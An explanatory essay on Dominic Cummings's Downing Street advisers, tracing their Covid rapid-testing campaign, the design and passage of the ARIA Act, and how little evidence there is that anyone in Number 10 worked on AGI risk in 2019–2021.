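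**Laura Gilbert** answered a different advert. She had a doctorate in particle physics from Oxford and had been chief technology officer of a medical technology start-up. After the start-up was sold, she was looking for something new and saw an online advert for a director of data science in Downing Street. She told DIGIT that she "threw a CV at it with absolutely no expectations whatsoever". She started in September 2020 and stayed until January 2025, according to LSE's *Laura Gilbert*, more than four years after Cummings left.

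Gilbert ran 10DS, short for "10 Data Science", which Number 10 set up in mid-2020. The team filled the gap in technical skills that Warner had noticed when he arrived. It did quick modelling and analysis for policy decisions and built prototypes. No10 Data Science describes its job as improving how "data, analysis and evidence" inform key decisions, and making the prime minister and his staff "intelligent customers of analysis". In *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*, the Institute for Government welcomed the emphasis on decisions but had doubts about putting the unit in Number 10.

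Penman's worry about like-minded recruits was partly justified. Warner and Phillips both already knew Cummings, and Phillips shared one of his main enthusiasms. But they did not join out of party loyalty. Warner belonged to no party, and Phillips says most of the new people had no background in politics. He also says they were willing to resign and go back to science, which would have made it easier for them to disagree with their boss.

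### What they did once the pandemic began

In January 2020 Warner spent much of his time on HS2, a planned high-speed railway, checking that the analysis in Johnson's briefing papers was good enough. He was also supposed to improve how Number 10 used polling. On 12 February he watched ministers rehearse for a pandemic in which the worst case was 840,000 deaths over sixteen weeks. On the way out he suggested to Vallance that he should attend SAGE, the group of scientists advising the government on the emergency. Warner went the next day and to almost every meeting after that, and the polling work never happened.

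Phillips was due to start earlier, but the government's personnel systems had more or less collapsed in the lockdown. While he waited, Warner rang and asked him to look for things the government was missing. Phillips spent about ten days in his parents' garden phoning people in Britain and America, and asked each to suggest five more people who thought differently. The ideas that came up included faster vaccine procurement and rapid testing of whole populations.

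Phillips's campaign for rapid tests, which ended with Johnson's order in the summer, is the best-documented example of the recruits' work. The rules' standard was PCR, a laboratory method that copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. The government put PCR's sensitivity, the share of infected people it correctly identifies, at 99%. Phillips told Statecraft that real tests did worse because of poor swabbing and handling, but his main argument did not depend on the figure being wrong.

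The number of cases a testing programme finds is the number of infected people, multiplied by the share of them who get a test, multiplied by the test's sensitivity. If 1,000 people in a town have the virus, and PCR tests with 99% sensitivity reach one in five of them, the tests find 198 cases. A rapid test that misses half of all infections finds 500 if everybody takes it. PCR finds more only if it reaches over half of the infected people, which is difficult when many have no symptoms and don't know they should get tested.

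Speed matters as well. Somebody who waits three days for a PCR result may infect other people in the meantime, while a rapid test gives an answer in about half an hour.

The weakness of mass testing is false alarms. If the rapid test gives a false positive to 1% of the town's 99,000 healthy people, 990 people will be told they have the virus, about twice the number of real cases found. At 0.1%, there are only 99 false alarms. The argument therefore depends on the test's specificity, which is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Phillips covered this when he briefed Johnson.

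This maths is not difficult, but it took until July to win the argument. (Phillips also says it took "four or five months" from April, which does not quite fit.) He blames a lack of scientific training among the officials who could have changed the rule. They could not judge the argument themselves, so they chose the official advice of major international bodies over a group of "weirdos and misfits". That was reasonable for non-experts, and it would have protected them from a lot of bad ideas.

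A conversation in a Number 10 corridor finally led to the meeting with Vallance and the other scientists. Someone asked Phillips how worried he was about the winter, and he said it could be much worse than the spring, with several months of lockdown. Phillips says people still argued for months after the meeting about why the government was doing this at all, until Sir John Bell, a professor of medicine at Oxford, began pushing for it. Schools, hospitals and care homes got the tests first. During the Omicron wave the government posted them to people's homes.

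Phillips concluded that anyone trying something outside the consensus should hire a separate team of people who already understand it. But he says personnel rules made it so difficult to employ the right experts full-time that he offered to pay some of them out of his own salary.

### Was AI risk anybody's job?

There is no sign that anyone was hired to work on AI risk. Warner was responsible for "data", which he says people in government used to mean records, their analysis, or the computer systems that deliver either. He also joined discussions about data protection and the new research agency. Phillips covered science and technology in general. Gilbert's team used data science to help Number 10 make decisions, much as Cummings had proposed in the advert.

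Logan Graham is the least certain case. His claimed brief as Johnson's lead adviser on AI could have included the risks from advanced systems, but an AI policy brief in 2020 would more likely have covered the subjects that the Office for AI already worked on.

Job descriptions didn't matter much for this group, though. Phillips says he and his colleagues "didn't really have a specific brief" and could look for opportunities and push them. An adviser worried about AGI could have raised it with Cummings or Johnson without needing permission. In 2020, however, they used much of that freedom to work on Covid.

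## How did the ARPA-style agency come about, and was AGI part of its purpose?

Apart from the pandemic work, the advisers' largest project was a new agency to fund science. Cummings asked for it before he joined Downing Street, the government announced it three months after he left, and Parliament passed the law creating it in February 2022. The agency is an obvious place to look for his concern about AGI, because it could give large sums to unusual researchers with very little scrutiny.

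### How ARPA's computing office worked

President Eisenhower founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik took the United States by surprise. ARPA's staff looked for good researchers elsewhere and paid them, rather than doing research themselves. According to The Conversation, Cummings was mainly interested in the 1962–1975 work of one department, the Information Processing Techniques Office. The office's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, thought that people would one day work directly with their own computers and that a single network would connect them all. The office paid for research on computer graphics, programming languages, ways for several people to share one machine, and artificial intelligence.

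At most science funders, a researcher writes a detailed proposal, other scientists review it, and a panel ranks it against others, so a proposal that half the reviewers think is mad will usually lose. An ARPA programme manager could decide to fund it. The manager had a budget and a broad aim, had to persuade a boss, and could end a project as quickly as start one.

The advisers' favourite example was the ARPANET, the network that led to the internet. Phillips told Statecraft that ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, agreed to it in a 20-minute conversation and approved about $1 million. Phillips says the other person in the room was Larry Roberts, but Cummings has said it was Bob Taylor. Taylor is more likely, because he ran the computing office from 1966 to 1969 and Roberts took over only afterwards, according to a memo on ARPA from the research institute VPRI (2004). Phillips's account also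 leaves out a lot of preparation. Licklider had written a well-known memo about an "intergalactic" network several years earlier, and the office had been funding computer scientists since 1962.

In a 47-page essay in 2018, Cummings argued that ARPA's few successes had outweighed its many failures by creating "trillions of dollars of value". He attributed the successes to low bureaucracy and high trust, with Licklider finding excellent people, leaving them alone, and making sure they talked to each other. Cummings wanted Britain to copy this after Brexit. *Dominic Cummings’ Billion-Dollar Brainchild* (Hencke, 2020) quotes his list of fields that a British ARPA might cover, which included "machine learning, robotics, energy, neuroscience, genetics, cognitive technologies" and ideas that seem crazy at the time. So in 2018 Cummings had AI in mind for the agency, as one field among several.

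It is not obvious that anyone can copy ARPA from a description. The VPRI memo calls ARPA's principles "elusive", and its author knew of no government or company using them in 2004.

### From Cummings's conditions to the Act

Johnson visited Cummings at home on Sunday 21 July 2019, three days before becoming prime minister, and asked him to help sort out Brexit. Cummings set four conditions, which Johnson accepted. Johnson had to be "deadly serious" about getting Brexit done and avoiding a second referendum, double the science budget, create "some ARPA-like entity", and support Cummings in changing how Whitehall and the Cabinet Office worked.

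This is Cummings's own account, from the Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), the transcript of a hearing on 17 March 2021. Nobody else was in the room when he made the four demands. Phillips also mentions them, but he joined nine months later and must have heard about them secondhand. Still, the government promised both the agency and the money within months, which fits Cummings's account. None of the four demands was about AI.

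The September 2019 meeting at Number 10, which Skidmore chaired, was the first sign of the agency outside government. New Scientist obtained the officials' discussion paper through a freedom of information request, and StatNano (2019) reposted its article. The officials proposed giving academics at least ten years of funding to work on "significant societal challenges", which sounds more like a generous grant scheme than ARPA. Times Higher Education's *Dominic Cummings’ science obsession* reported that some people in universities feared Cummings would "smash the buffers" between government and decisions about research.

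The government included the idea in the Queen's Speech of October 2019, its list of planned laws for the coming session. The Conservatives then put it in their election manifesto, and the new government repeated it in a second Queen's Speech that December, as a House of Lords briefing records. Of these, the manifesto mattered most inside Whitehall. Phillips says whenever an official objected that the agency was risky, the advisers replied that the country had voted for "high-risk, high-reward" research.

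Accounts differ on how much money the manifesto promised. Phillips remembers £800 million, while Hencke gives £250 million and says that Rishi Sunak, the new chancellor, more than tripled it. The figure in the March 2020 Budget was £800 million.

People also disagreed about whether the agency should be part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which already distributed about £8 billion a year. *Visions of ARPA*, published by the think tank Policy Exchange in January 2020, contained rival designs by Bonvillian, King and colleagues. Two of the contributors were former science ministers. According to Hencke, Jo Johnson, the prime minister's brother, wanted the agency tied to UKRI, and David Willetts wanted it to be more independent. Cummings thought that putting it inside UKRI would defeat its purpose, and that ministers who wanted to do so should just give UKRI the money. He told MPs that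 UKRI's head, Ottoline Leyser, agreed.

Cummings says he worked mainly on science funding in January 2020. The pandemic then interrupted this work for several months. When it resumed, a group met twice a week in the Cabinet Room. The group included Cummings, Phillips, Vallance, Leyser and officials of various ranks, among them Zak Lawton, a junior official whom Phillips describes as brilliant.

The group could test each rule against the pandemic by asking whether an agency bound by it would have been able to buy Covid tests, find the right experts and run a trial quickly. Phillips had seen how slow the existing system was. One of the two main British trials of Covid treatments ran out of patients in the first wave and did not give anyone a drug until June, more than two months into lockdown.

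The Treasury nearly stopped the plan for a separate law. In September or October 2020, after a year of discussion, Treasury officials produced new legal advice that the agency did not need an Act of Parliament. Cummings says they were afraid that if one body were exempt from the usual rules, every other body would ask for the same exemption. Their fear was reasonable, since he did want to remove many of those rules for everyone.

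He left in November with no bill published. The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on 19 February 2021. Three days later, Kwarteng told the Commons that the agency fulfilled the manifesto commitment (Kwarteng, *2021 Statement on the Advance Research and Invention Agency*, 2021). The bill came out in early March. The Lords considered it from November 2021 to January 2022, and it became law on 24 February 2022 (UK Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill returns to the Lords*, 2022).

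At the March 2021 hearing, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, teased Cummings that his anti-bureaucratic agency had "the gestation period of an elephant". Clark asked why the most powerful person in Downing Street after Johnson had not managed to create it. Cummings blamed Brexit, then Covid, then Whitehall. All three explanations are plausible, but the delay also suggests how much he depended on other people. Phillips and Vallance stayed on after he left, and Kwarteng took the bill to Parliament.

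### The design, and the reason for each part

Cummings had opened his March 2019 post on AGI with a slogan from John Boyd, an American colonel who tried to reform the Pentagon in the 1970s: "People, ideas, machines — in that order!" Phillips says the group based ARIA on it. In his experience, government sets up a process first, then settles on a policy, and finally looks for someone to run it. For ARIA, the group decided to find exceptional leaders first and let them choose the research, the staff and the procedures.

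Cummings thought finding those leaders was the hardest part. People who had worked with ARPA in the 1960s told him that great funders seemed rarer than Nobel prizewinners. He told the committee that the agency would fail if the government appointed "some bog-standard vice-chancellor".

The next level down is the programme manager. The UK Government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (March 2021) illustrates the role with an invented example. An industrial engineer applies with an idea for a personal flying vehicle. Within weeks, ARIA pays her £50,000 to spend three months on a proper proposal. If the proposal is good enough, ARIA hires her and gives her £20 million over five years. She funds research on light materials at Glasgow, Oxford and MIT, commissions work on fuel from universities and companies, and hires consultants to study the transport market in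 2050. Each decision needs the approval of only two people, and she can drop a project if the evidence no longer supports it.

This would be difficult with a normal **business case**, the document in which a public body explains years ahead how much it will spend, on what, and with what benefits. The engineer cannot know in her first year which materials will work. Phillips says ARIA's business case was "essentially" empty, and that its board took responsibility for the money instead of Whitehall.

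As an example of what he wanted to avoid, Cummings told the committee that in 2020 officials spent eight months emailing each other about a business case for funding pure mathematics, until he got them into a room and the Treasury admitted it was a mistake. Mathematicians also had to fill in a form predicting the impact of their research, and he says it took him 18 months to get rid of it. He pointed out that Alan Turing could hardly have predicted digital computers and the breaking of Enigma on such a form in 1936.

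ARIA is also exempt from public procurement rules, which would require it to hold slow competitions when it buys things. The government wanted programme managers to be able to get new scientific equipment quickly. It justified ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law, which lets anyone request documents from a public body, on the grounds that the agency would be small and answering requests would take up its staff's time.

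Section 3 of the UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* allows ARIA to give particular weight to the potential benefits of research that carries "a high risk of failure". This protects managers whose projects fail, since an auditor cannot treat failure alone as proof of bad judgement. Cummings had heard from people who ran such agencies that "if it is not failing, then it is failing". He told MPs that perhaps a third of projects might work out brilliantly, then said the true share was probably lower.

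The last important feature is the minister's power to close ARIA after ten years. The minister must consult ARIA and then get both Houses of Parliament to approve the regulations, which is a little harder than signing a piece of paper, as Phillips puts it. The clause also protects the agency, because a government that wanted to close it before 24 February 2032 would need a new Act. The government could get much the same result by cutting ARIA's funding, since the Act allows ministers to make grants to the agency but does not oblige them to.

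Cummings was unhappy with the bill. He wanted a director, at most four trustees, and no ministers involved in spending decisions. The Labour MP Graham Stringer thought the bill let ministers take complete control whenever they liked. Kwarteng replied that Parliament needed some oversight and that he thought the balance was about right.

The final Act partly supports both of them. Ministers have no general power to choose projects. But the business secretary appoints the chair and the first chief executive, can give ARIA orders for national security reasons, and can remove most of the non-executive board members on any grounds they consider "appropriate". A determined minister could therefore change ARIA's direction by changing its board.

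### What the critics said

Terence Kealey, a long-standing opponent of state-funded science, rejected the historical case for a British ARPA. Kealey (2021), in *History suggests the ‘British ARPA’ will be a wasteful failure*, wrote that ARPA "begat only more failure". In The Spectator, he credited the breakthroughs in personal computing to PARC, the Palo Alto laboratory of the photocopier company Xerox, and argued that they happened because the American government had cut ARPA. He wrote that there are only so many good researchers, and if the state employs them, industry cannot.

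PARC did much of the work, but Bob Taylor went there from ARPA's computing office, where he had spent years finding and funding computer scientists. Without that earlier spending, Xerox might not have been able to assemble its group at PARC. The ARPANET was ARPA's own project. Phillips adds that markets seldom pay for research whose profits are decades away, and gives the example of mRNA vaccines, which DARPA (as ARPA is now called) funded early on.

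Kealey's scepticism is more useful against Cummings's arithmetic. Cummings told MPs that a few hundred million dollars had generated "tens of trillions" in value. He was crediting ARPA with everything companies later built on its research, and assuming nobody else would have invented computer networks. He also chose the most famous office of a large agency in its best years. There is a strong case that ARPA was one important cause of the internet, but nobody can use it to calculate what return a British copy would earn.

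Another objection was that ARIA had no customer. DARPA belongs to the Department of Defense, which has a use for new technology and the money to buy it. Emma Salisbury, writing in War on the Rocks, agreed with Cummings about Licklider's management but worried that ARIA lacked a defence customer. Stringer asked why the bill did not mention defence, and another MP, Aaron Bell, suggested making the health department the client.

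Cummings answered that veterans of the early ARPA regretted its shift towards defence in the 1970s, because managers then had to invent military reasons for funding things like the internet. Kwarteng said the Ministry of Defence had its own research and ARIA was modelled on the ARPA of the 1960s. The government hoped ARIA would work with several departments.

I find this only half convincing.

The ARPA of the 1960s was also part of the Pentagon and funded from its budget, even when its managers had wide freedom. An agency with several possible customers may find that none feels obliged to use what it produces. ARIA can make up for this by working with investors or taking shares in start-ups, though this works better for a product like a new battery than for a system that only a government would buy.

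Labour wanted ministers to give ARIA a mission. The innovation foundation Nesta had made a similar case in The Conversation, using climate change as its example. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative on the committee, asked Cummings whether the plan amounted to "boiling the ocean with 800 million quid". Phillips replied that if the government knew what the mission should be, it could give the job to UKRI. The people who set up ARPA after Sputnik could not have told it to create the personal computer industry.

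This is a good argument against a narrow mission, but ARPA had a broad one, which was to stop rivals from surprising the United States with new technology. Cummings suggested that ARIA's mission should be to speed up scientific discovery far beyond what is normal and seek "strategic advantage" for Britain in some fields. Parliament chose a vaguer mission, under which ARIA must have regard to the desirability of benefiting the United Kingdom through economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life. These aims would cover almost any useful research.

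The secrecy worried MPs because the government had just been through a scandal over contracts for protective equipment. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, raised the freedom of information exemption with Kwarteng, and Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party asked Cummings whether "extreme freedom" would lead to "extreme cronyism". Kwarteng pointed out that ARIA would have to publish accounts and report to Parliament every year. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, would also audit it.

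Cummings replied that the existing rules had not prevented the failures of 2020. He said that General Groves had handed out about 2% of American GDP on the Manhattan Project (the true share was about half that), often on a handshake, and that Congress found no corruption afterwards. But Groves was working in wartime towards one goal, and everyone could see whether the bomb worked. If two thirds of ARIA's projects are supposed to fail, outsiders will find it hard to tell a risky project chosen on merit from a favour to a friend. Accounts show who got the money, but not why, or whom ARIA turned down. The administrative argument for exempting ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act is weak by comparison, since the public knew about the 2019 plans partly because New Scientist had used that Act.

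ARIA's initial budget of £800 million is small for an agency that can fund any science. DARPA spends over $3 billion a year, so the whole £800 million would fund it for about four months. Cummings accepted that this was too little in the long run, and imagined ARIA's budget growing to between £3 billion and £5 billion a year. But he thought it was enough to start with, because freedom mattered more than money and the research behind the internet had cost only a few hundred million dollars over 15 years.

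A small budget limits how many programmes ARIA can fund. At £20 million each, the price in the government's example, £800 million pays for 40 programmes. If each has a 2% chance of a breakthrough on the scale of the internet, the chance that all 40 fail to produce one is about 45% (0.98^40). With £3 billion, ARIA could run 150 programmes, and that chance would fall to about 5%. The 2% is only an illustration, but it helps explain what Phillips calls the biggest risk, that after ten years people will not know whether the idea was bad or ARIA made too few bets.

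### Was AGI part of the purpose?

AGI was not part of ARIA's official purpose. The Act names no field of research, and defines science to include all the sciences, the social sciences and technology. In the policy statement, the UK Government mentions AI once, alongside quantum computing and robotics, as an example of a technology with many uses, and does not mention AGI or AI safety. According to the House of Lords briefing, MPs' main concerns about the bill were ARIA's mandate and the freedom of information exemption. Someone may have mentioned AGI in passing during a year of debate, but if so it had no effect on the Act.

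AGI is harder to rule out as a private motive. The best evidence is what Cummings told the committee in March 2021, when he had left government and could speak freely. Monaghan asked him which threats had made him want more money for science. He named pandemics, engineered pandemics, and nuclear weapons that launch on warning, which he called "a massive nightmare". He did not mention AGI, which he had discussed alongside nuclear weapons and engineered diseases two years earlier in *On the referendum #31*.

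He may have thought that MPs would find AGI eccentric. He also said he was deliberately keeping quiet about what ARIA should fund, because his views on that had no value. But he did make some suggestions, including home testing, genetic sequencing and faster vaccine production, and he could have added AI safety.

AI came up in other contexts. Cummings advised against writing "buzzwords like AI, quantum, net zero" into ARIA's mission. He also mentioned China's plans to spend vast sums on AI, and complained that Demis Hassabis had had to go to California to find investors for DeepMind because British funders did not think of backing a team like that. He wanted ARIA to be able to give a visionary £50 million a year for ten years, a total of £500 million, which is well over half of its initial budget.

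DeepMind's founders had set out to build AGI, so a model Cummings offered for ARIA was the kind of company whose success had worried him in 2019. The two views are compatible, since he had also wanted Britain to have a strong AI industry, but at the hearing he talked only about industry and said nothing about making such a company's work safe.

Other people did ask for AI safety to be part of the agency's work. In a submission to the committee, Bostrom, Belfield and Hilton, from existential-risk research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, recommended that the agency focus on biological risks, risks from AI, and forecasting. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose writing on superintelligent machines had done much to make AGI risk a serious subject, but most of the submission's AI proposals were about existing systems. It called for research on inputs that attackers design to fool models, on ways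 to detect faked videos, and on ways to test deep learning systems before lives depend on them. It also suggested formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system will do what its designers intend. This is close to Omohundro's idea of starting with limited systems that people can prove safe. The government did not adopt these focus areas, and it refused to adopt anyone else's.

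In the same submission, Bostrom and colleagues warned about the ARPA model itself. They thought the freewheeling agency of the 1960s had done harm when individual managers acted alone, and gave the example of Agent Orange, the defoliant American forces used in Vietnam. They wanted ARIA to ask before each project whether it might regret developing the technology, and to have a mechanism for reviewing ethical and social problems as the research went on. Cummings told MPs that "individuals have to be able to place bets, not committees".

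This conflicts with the warning about a "blind search" by small, secretive teams that he had quoted in 2019. An ARIA programme manager with £20 million and two bosses to persuade could end up conducting such a search. Ministers can stop ARIA's work on national security grounds, but the government explained that power mainly as protection against hostile states. The Act does not require a safety review of research that might go wrong by accident.

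Because the government refused to set a mission for the agency, whoever ran it could decide what to do about AI. Kwarteng promised an innovation strategy with "tramlines", but said that ARIA's head could adopt, adapt or reject them. The first chief executive was free to ignore AI safety or to spend a good part of the budget on it, and ARIA later funded AI safety research.

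## What did the advisers do about AGI while in government?

There is very little evidence from 2019–2021 that anyone in Number 10 worked on AGI. Most of the information comes from Cummings and Phillips, who talked about it after they had left and had reason to want to look far-sighted. Speeches and documents from the time are more reliable but leave a lot out, because advisers do much of their work in conversation.

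### Johnson's speech to the United Nations

On 24 September 2019, two months after Cummings arrived, Johnson gave a speech about technology to the UN General Assembly. UN News' *UK’s Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* (2019) inaccurately reported that he spoke mainly about "the looming threat of artificial intelligence run amok".

The official text of Johnson's *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (2019) has one line about killer machines. Johnson asked whether AI would mean robots that care for the elderly or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He also asked whether synthetic biology would bring "terrifying limbless chickens" to dinner tables, and whether nanotechnology would leave tiny robots multiplying in human cells. He was joking about the worst case for each technology. He then rejected "anti-scientific pessimism" and said he was "profoundly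 optimistic".

Johnson spent much more of the speech on data and surveillance. He imagined a voice assistant that spies on its owner, a city full of sensors, and an algorithm that refuses people mortgages and cannot consider their excuses. He said that people had controlled earlier inventions such as the steam engine, but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". His example was that it is hard to hide your thoughts from Google. He also worried that somebody might have programmed machines to fool us. In both examples, a company or government uses a machine against other people and the machine does what its makers want, so neither describes the alignment problem.

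Johnson wanted countries to agree on principles for new technology and to pay more attention to the bodies that write technical standards. He invited everyone to a summit planned for London in 2020, the year the pandemic began. Cummings had written in March 2019 that the world needed a new global institution, so he might have liked the idea of a summit. But Johnson proposed nothing specific to AGI, and it isn't clear whether Cummings helped write the speech.

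### Contacts with AI companies

There seems to be no published record, including in answers to information requests, of Johnson or his advisers meeting DeepMind, OpenAI or any other AI laboratory to discuss AGI. This is only weak evidence that the advisers held no such meetings. The government publishes ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but for special advisers it publishes only gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior people in the media. Phillips could therefore have met DeepMind regularly without the meetings being listed.

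The best-documented contact was on 12 March 2020, when Cummings met 22 technology companies at Number 10, including Google, which owned DeepMind, and asked how they could help with Covid. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported the meeting. Its reporters spoke to 17 contractors, former government employees and members of Cummings's team, and obtained government documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Their sources said Cummings wanted a unit in Number 10 that would monitor departments through live data, and a cabinet of six or seven ministers instead of 22. The documents linked better data to policies such as investment in poorer regions.

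The article does not mention AGI. The reporters were looking for ways to make Cummings seem strange, and a fear of superintelligent machines would have served that purpose well. Their sources might not have known about any such fear, since many worked on data and IT, but the omission is some evidence that he did not talk about AGI much at work.

The Covid inquiry is less useful here because it investigated the pandemic. One of its exhibits is a blog post in which Cummings (2023) explains why he agreed to work for Johnson. He saw a "chance to improve science, defence, Whitehall and more", which could include AGI but does not mention it. More evidence may emerge, as Cummings (2025) says that the inquiry has not published his second testimony. He attributes this to his criticism of the inquiry.

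### What Cummings said afterwards

On 21 June 2021, seven months after he left, Cummings answered questions online from paying subscribers to his newsletter, including one about AGI. According to The Journal's *Dominic Cummings steps up criticism of Boris Johnson’s suitability for office*, he replied that the first country to get it might be able to "subdue" all the others "and destroy us all". He said that AGI "ought to be a massive focus of government thinking but it is not", and that nothing like it would get serious attention in Number 10 until Johnson had gone.

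The Journal also reported that this was "despite his efforts while in Downing Street". This is the earliest claim that Cummings did anything about AGI in office, but the words are the reporter's paraphrase. Cummings may have claimed that he had pushed for a policy on AGI, or he may have said in passing that he had tried to interest people in it.

He was also campaigning publicly to show that Johnson was unfit to be prime minister, and a neglected danger to humanity helped his case. He may still have been sincere, since he had written about the danger at length before he took the job. But he had not mentioned AGI when an MP asked him about threats three months earlier, and in June he was answering a reader's question. *The best and worst of Cummings’s online Q&A*, by The Spectator's gossip columnist Steerpike, included his remarks that day on China's investment in advanced technology, Scotland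 and Bismarck. It left out his remark about AGI, which may not have seemed worth reporting to a political journalist in 2021.

Cummings gave more detail in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject. He described two efforts, the first of which was wearing a T-shirt from a visit to OpenAI. In *Snippets 10*, a newsletter from March that year, he says he wore it to Number 10 in July 2019, hoping to make people think about politics and technology. Later in the year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview titled *Dominic Cummings*, that he wore it on his first day to make the point that people should be paying attention to AI, and that in 2019–20 people thought this "extremely eccentric". He doesn't mention anyone asking him about it.

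The second effort was the data science team, which he wrote in *Snippets 10* was "intended to help No10 deal with AI generally". This is more substantial, but it does not quite match what he said when recruiting. The January 2020 advert presented AI as a tool for the team to use, whereas in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, he presented it as something the team was meant to help the government cope with. He may have had both in mind all along, since a group of data scientists could also have explained to the prime minister what the latest language models could do and where they might lead.

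But Number 10 had more basic problems. Cummings told Patel that when he arrived, three people could not work on the same press release in a shared document. Officials spent months arguing about whether Google Docs or Microsoft Teams was easier for China and Russia to spy on.

The best evidence of how AGI ranked among Cummings's aims is in his *Q&A*, a page on his website that he seems to have drafted in mid-2023 and added to since. In it he lists sixteen things he spent his time on in Number 10 apart from Covid, including forecasting, defence, nuclear weapons, science funding, energy, apprenticeships, judicial review and the layout of the offices.

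AI appears in three of the sixteen. In one, Cummings mentions recruiting Graham, whom he describes as an AI researcher, alongside Phillips. Another includes "AI and drones" in a list of energy and technology issues. The third is about which regulations to scrap or change, and in it he complains that Brussels would regulate data and AI badly. He does not mention AGI or AI safety. By 2023, saying that he had worked on them would have helped his reputation a lot, so the omission is more convincing than his claims about the T-shirt and the data team.

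He also has a lot to say about other dangers. He says he spent more of 2020 on nuclear weapons than on politics, and he told Patel about long discussions with officials on the state and safety of Britain's weapons, held in bunkers where phones were not allowed.

In the summer of 2020 Cummings also called a meeting about biological threats. Officials kept telling him not to worry, because the things he was asking about were impossible or ten years away. He had brought a young neuroscientist called James (almost certainly James Phillips) without telling the officials who he was. At the end Cummings asked James for his opinion, and James said he had personally done nearly all of these things in the laboratory in the previous two or three years.

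This would also have been a good way to start on AGI. An adviser could have asked officials when they expected human-level AI and what they would do about it, with a DeepMind researcher in the room to check the answers. Cummings describes no such meeting, and in *Snippets 10* he says he never heard politicians mention AI alignment.

### What Phillips heard from researchers

Phillips is the only adviser who describes talking to AI researchers about the danger while in office. In *Mind games*, an article for The Spectator, Phillips (2023) writes that his team in Number 10 "would often speak with frontline artificial intelligence researchers" and grew increasingly worried. By his account, researchers at technology companies thought they were much closer to superintelligent AI than anybody was saying in public, and some were frightened of what they were making. They did not know how to control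 their systems, which did things they could not predict or understand.

Phillips doesn't say when these conversations happened. Cummings was there for only the first seven of Phillips's roughly 29 months in government, and Phillips spent much of that time on Covid. If his team's concern grew gradually, as he says, most of it probably developed in 2021 and 2022, and some of the conversations may have come after the National AI Strategy. Phillips introduces himself in the article as one of Cummings's "weirdos and misfits", which could easily suggest that all this happened under Cummings.

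Phillips was a lead author on a report on AI by Tony Blair and William Hague. He published the article a few days before the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park to argue for regulation, and he opened it with a story that supported his argument, about frightened researchers confiding in Number 10. He does not name the researchers, their companies or the other members of his team, so nobody can check the story.

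Still, Phillips's claim that the advisers learned more from ordinary researchers than from the heads of the leading laboratories is quite believable. He had phoned around scientists for ideas about Covid and could easily have done the same with AI. Cummings also complained in *Snippets 10* that the laboratory heads had mostly not told governments what they really thought, which, if true, would have made ordinary researchers the better source.

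Phillips's account also does him little credit. He can describe every stage of his campaign for rapid Covid tests, but he does not say what his team did with the information. In *Mind games* he calls for outside audits of AI models before release, limits on the computing power used in training, and "kill switches", but he does not claim to have suggested any of these while in government. He also complained in 2023 that "nothing has been done for the last three to four years", a period that includes all of his time in Number 10.

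### Why so little happened

Brexit and Covid are the obvious explanations. Until the election in December 2019, the government was in a constitutional crisis and could have fallen at any time. Covid began to take up much of Cummings's time in February 2020. That left January, when he started work on the data science team, forecasting, procurement and civil service reform.

This explains why he had little time but not how he used it. Even in 2019 he held meetings about research funding and start-ups. From May 2020 he ran a meeting in the Cabinet Room every Wednesday, while Johnson was answering questions in Parliament, on speeding up infrastructure and procurement. He also worked on a defence review, which he says was one reason he did not resign that summer. The Brexit negotiations took little of his attention in 2020. He had time to deal with the A66 road, so he could have spent an hour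 on AGI.

Cummings blamed Johnson's lack of interest. In *Q&A*, he says he insisted on a briefing about nuclear weapons for Johnson in the autumn of 2020. According to Cummings, Johnson checked his phone afterwards and said crossly, "WHAT a waste of my time". If the story is true, a prime minister bored by the nuclear weapons he was responsible for was not going to worry about AGI, which didn't exist yet. However, Cummings had fallen out badly with Johnson, so his account may be unreliable.

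Blaming Johnson also conflicts with Cummings's reasons for taking the job. He and his colleagues knew in 2019 that Johnson had no interest in policy, and thought this might help them because he might agree to things that officials considered extreme. Johnson had accepted the demand for a British ARPA on that basis. Neither Cummings nor Phillips says that anyone asked Johnson to act on AGI, so it is hard to blame him for refusing.

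A better explanation is that nobody in government was responsible for AGI. Cummings could call a meeting on biological threats because there were officials whose job was to prevent them. For AGI, he would have had to persuade the Office for AI to take on a new subject, or start something new.

Cummings told Patel that the intelligence agencies could have found out a great deal about who was running China's AI projects and where the data centres were. He said they would not do so without instructions, and that politicians were not interested enough to give any. In 2020 Cummings himself was meeting the agencies and asking how they chose their targets. By his own account, he was almost the only political person who had discussed such things with them for years. He was therefore one of the few people who could have suggested AI as a target, but he does not say that he did.

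The simplest remaining explanation is that **AGI was not one of the advisers' priorities**. It was missing from Cummings's demands to Johnson, the advert, the plans for ARIA and Cummings's list of how he spent his time.

He could reply that he was working on AGI indirectly. He argues in *Q&A* that governments will eventually fail to prevent a disaster with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, and that the only way out, if there is one, is to rebuild political institutions and find new ways for countries to cooperate. On this view, the data team, the forecasting work and the science agency all counted as work on AGI, because a government that could not share a document could not have dealt with AGI. This may be what he meant in June 2021. The theory is reasonable, but it makes AGI easy to put off, because some other part of the government will always need repair first.

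He says that a 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to nearly 100% in the long term. The chance is about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99^100), but it was only about 1.3% over his sixteen months in Number 10, for all the dangers combined. So an adviser who expected to leave within a year or two would nearly always have something more urgent to do.

Some of the work **may have stayed private**. Cummings says that some of his recruits joined as officials to avoid publicity, and that parts of what he did on security are "not suitable for blogging". In *Snippets 10* he also declined to say in public what governments should do about AI. But a secret programme on AGI seems unlikely, because Cummings has written openly about drone strikes, special forces and the hidden costs of nuclear weapons, and Phillips described his conversations with researchers in The Spectator. Unpublished notes or drafts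 are more plausible, and Graham, whose brief was closest to AI, is the most likely person to have written them.

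## Did the interest reach the government's AI policy documents?

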